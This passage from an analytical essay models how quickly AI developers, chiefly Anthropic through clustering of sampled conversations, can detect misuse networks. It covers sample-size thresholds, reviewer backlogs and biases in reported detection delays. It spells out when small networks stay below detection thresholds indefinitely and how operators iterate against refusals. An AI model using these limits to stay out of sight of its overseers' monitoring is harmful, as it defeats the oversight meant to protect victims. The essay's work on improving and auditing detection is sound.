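Other companies may learn of misuse before publication, because Anthropic often shares technical details privately with partners and authorities. In the espionage case, it began notifying affected organisations during the ten-day investigation. Organisations outside these arrangements wait longest, such as a small AI company that hosts an open model, or a newspaper that doesn't know a hacktivist is interested in it.

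### How large a network has to be

Clustering can find a network only if enough of its conversations enter the sample. Suppose the network produces a share *p* of all conversations, a run samples *S* of them, and an analyst needs *m* similar conversations before noticing anything. Then the network is large enough when

*pS* ≥ *m*

Anthropic doesn't publish a value for *m*. A reasonable guess is 100, because Tamkin and colleagues assume clusters of that size when they estimate the cost of a run. A group much smaller than that will probably end up inside a larger cluster. The table applies this threshold to samples of several sizes, at the same 2024 prices.

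| Conversations sampled | Smallest share found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | $49 |
| 250,000 | 0.04% | $122 |
| 500,000 | 0.02% | $244 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | about $490 |
| 2,281,911 | 0.0044% | about $1,110 |

All but the smallest of these sizes come from real runs. Each outside research group in Anthropic's 2026 pilot received results from about 250,000 conversations. The 2024 classifier audit covered 500,000, a survey of how people use Claude covered a million, and a comparison of languages had the largest sample. Anthropic hasn't said how large its safety runs are.

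Because sampling is random, a network with an expected 100 conversations in the sample will reach the threshold of 100 only about half the time. For a 95% chance, the expected number has to be about 118, so in a sample of a million conversations, networks that make up more than roughly 0.012% of traffic will reliably reach the threshold.

The sampling method matters too, because sampling Claude's replies over-represents long conversations. Suppose a typical conversation has five replies but each of a spammer's has only one. A network with 0.01% of the conversations then has about 0.002% of the replies. A sample of a million replies would include about 20 of the network's conversations, compared with about 100 in a sample of a million conversations.

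Waiting longer doesn't help when the network is too small. On a service with five million conversations a day, a network that sends 100 a day accounts for 0.002% of the total, and that share is the same after a year because everyone else's conversations accumulate too. Each run of a million conversations would contain about 20 from the network, so it could go unnoticed indefinitely. To collect 100 in a day, the developer would have to process all five million conversations, which would cost about $2,440.

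A developer that knows which subject to watch can find a network with less money and less of people's time. Suppose a network has 0.005% of all traffic, all of it about an election, and elections make up 1% of traffic. The network then has 0.5% of the election conversations, and a sample of 20,000 election conversations is enough to reveal it. A model still has to screen two million conversations to find those 20,000. At the same prices, screening and clustering would cost about $660, instead of about $980 to cluster all two million. The larger saving is in people's time, because there are about 200 clusters to review instead of about 20,000.

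### Runs and reviewers

Once a network is large enough, its average detection delay is approximately

*D* = *a* + *I*/2 + *r* + *q*

Here *a* is the time the network takes to accumulate enough conversations, *I* is the interval between runs, *r* is the length of a run, and *q* is the wait for a reviewer. The interval is halved because the next run starts, on average, half an interval after the network becomes large enough.

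A network might send 1,000 of the same service's five million daily conversations. If the developer samples a million conversations once a week from the previous seven days, a network active all week would contribute about 200. It would therefore need three and a half days to contribute 100, and the next run would come another three and a half days later on average. If the developer instead samples a million conversations every day from that day's traffic, the network would need only half a day to contribute 100, and the next run would come another half day later on average.

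The run itself should be quick. If a model takes five seconds to summarise a conversation and the developer processes 500 at a time, a million summaries take less than three hours. Naming the clusters adds a little more time.

Reviewing the results takes much more effort. A million conversations in clusters of 100 make 10,000 clusters. Suppose 1% look suspicious, each takes an hour to review, and four reviewers each finish six a day. They can review the 100 suspicious clusters from a weekly run in just over four days. With daily runs, 100 new ones arrive each day and the team finishes 24. After 30 days the backlog is 2,280 clusters, or 95 days of work for the team.

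| Average delay in days | Weekly runs | Daily runs, enough reviewers | Daily runs, same four reviewers after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating conversations | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Waiting for a run | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Running the analysis | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Waiting for a reviewer | 2 | 0.5 | 95 |
| Total | about 9 | about 1.5 | about 96 |

The last column assumes that reviewers take clusters in order of arrival, which is unrealistic. They could instead start with the fastest-growing clusters or have a model make a first pass. They could also skip clusters they had already cleared, although this is hard because two Clio runs never produce quite the same clusters. Even so, more frequent runs help little unless the developer can also review more results. Daily runs of a million conversations would cost about $178,000 a year at 2024 prices, and the reviewers would probably cost more.

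Reviewing older traffic adds a delay that this example leaves out. The million conversations in the 2024 survey came from an eight-day period, and those in the classifier audit came from two weeks. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity connected with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate biology research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science. A review this long can find a project that a weekly run missed, but some of the activity is a month old before anyone looks at it.

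Developing the question can take longer than all of these stages, since Anthropic's researchers spend several weeks on theirs. A safety team can reuse a question that already works, but a new kind of misuse may need a new one.

### How fast the harm happens

Some attacks are over before a daily analysis begins. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes breaches that took two to three hours. In one, an attacker used a single stolen developer token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. According to Anthropic, samples of malware from the Russian-speaking developer whom Clio exposed appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malicious code, within two hours of Claude writing it.

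An analysis that starts at a fixed time each day has a one in eight chance of starting during a three-hour breach, and a weekly analysis has a less than 2% chance. Even if the analysis started during the breach, the attacker would probably finish before it did. Of these methods, only a classifier that checks requests as they arrive can interrupt such an attack.

Aggregate analysis can still protect later victims. The extortion campaign may have affected 17 organisations in about a month, so catching the criminal a week earlier might have spared about four of them. His ransom notes gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay. A developer could warn victims before the deadline if it identified them within a day, but not if it needed nine days. The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days left less time to protect later victims. A weekly analysis would have had a slightly better than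 even chance of starting during those four days, but reviewers would most likely not have seen its results until after the last attack.

The method is better suited to slower operations. Weapon software takes time to write and test, and the drone-swarm group had worked for at most about fifteen weeks when Anthropic stopped it. Fake newsrooms need time to find readers. But in model copying, the damage grows with every exchange, so each day of delay at Alibaba's peak gave the company almost three million more exchanges.

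Waiting for the harm to become public is a poor alternative, because victims seldom know which model the attacker used. The extortionist's victims knew about the attack immediately, because his ransom notes appeared on their screens when their machines started up, but they had no way of knowing that Claude had written the notes. The ransomware seller advertised on criminal forums from January 2025, but buyers would not have learned from the advertisement that Claude had done most of the programming.

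Tips from outside can arrive at any time. Anthropic found the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and the Kenyan marketer through tips, but doesn't say how long either had been using Claude. Sometimes outside information is available before the misuse begins. In February 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product whose functions closely match what a vendor later used Claude to build. Anthropic banned that vendor's account in June 2026, more than three years after the article. A developer that collects such articles knows what to look for before the customer signs up, but only if somebody has already exposed that customer.

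A benchmark gives feedback much sooner. Suppose it has 1,000 questions and the model needs 20 seconds for each. If the developer asks 100 at a time, the answers are ready in less than four minutes, and another model can grade them in a few more minutes. An engineer can therefore change a safeguard in the morning and have a new score by lunch, although tests in which an agent works on a long task can take hours. Information about real operators takes days at best. The benchmark is faster because somebody has already decided what counts as a failure and written the questions, which may have taken months. It also measures something different, since a score can't show that 300 accounts belong to one person.

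Operators get quick feedback too. They know immediately when Claude refuses a request or an account stops working. When the rocket group in Yemen had a test launch that apparently failed, its members were asking Claude why within hours. The Russian espionage group's agents rewrote its malware whenever a security product recognised it. A developer that takes two months to adjust a classifier gives such a group time for many rounds of testing.

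### Why the reported delays mislead

An operation has a detection delay only if somebody detects it. Suppose 100 operations start on the same day, and a developer finds 40 of them within two weeks and never finds the other 60. The developer could truthfully report that it took no more than two weeks to find each operation in its records, although most of the 100 are still running.

The closing date of a report introduces another bias. An operation that began in May 2026 could appear in Anthropic's September report only if Anthropic had stopped it by the end of August. Operations from May that took longer to discover will appear in a later report, if at all. The drone-swarm case therefore couldn't have shown a delay of six months, however slow Anthropic's methods were.

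For example, suppose ten operations start on the first day of each month from January to August, and the developer finds five of each ten after one month and the other five after six. A report that closes at the end of August would include 35 operations found after one month but only ten found after six, which are those that started in January and February. The average delay in the report would be about 2.1 months, while the true average is 3.5.

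Developers also choose which discoveries to publish, and a preference like Anthropic's for notable cases may bias the figures in the other direction. An operation that ran for months usually has more victims and evidence, so it makes a better case study than an account banned on its first day. The North Korean accounts are a rare exception, probably included because of who was behind them. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had "disrupted and reported" more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. That figure excludes any network it disrupted but didn't report.

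The missed operations and the closing date make detection look faster than it is, while the preference for notable cases probably makes it look slower. We can't tell which effect is larger without the unpublished cases, so averaging the delays in the table would be pointless even if more dates were available.

### What developers would have to publish

The most useful addition would be a set of dates for every confirmed operation, including unremarkable ones. These should cover the first request connected with the misuse, the first alert, a person's recognition of the operation, the first and last bans, and the introduction of any changed safeguard. Dates rounded to the week would be precise enough for most purposes and reveal little to an operator. A developer worried about individual cases could publish only the medians and the slowest tenth, separately for each kind of first signal. Readers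 could then see whether clustering finds operations sooner than classifiers or outside tips do.

Developers should also publish how many suspicious clusters are waiting for review and how long the oldest has waited. Outsiders could then check whether reviewers are the bottleneck, as the example above suggests they might be. Knowing the length of the queue would help an operator much less than knowing the cluster counts that Anthropic keeps secret.

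None of this would account for the operations nobody finds. To estimate those, a developer's staff could open test networks of different sizes on known dates, without telling the reviewers, and have them send harmless requests, such as requests for garden-furniture keywords. If the reviewers found 12 of 20 such networks within 30 days, the median delay should be calculated over all 20, with the eight missed networks counted as taking more than 30 days. That median would fall between the delays for the tenth and eleventh discoveries. A median of only the 12 found networks would fall between the sixth and seventh, which would make the method look faster than it is.
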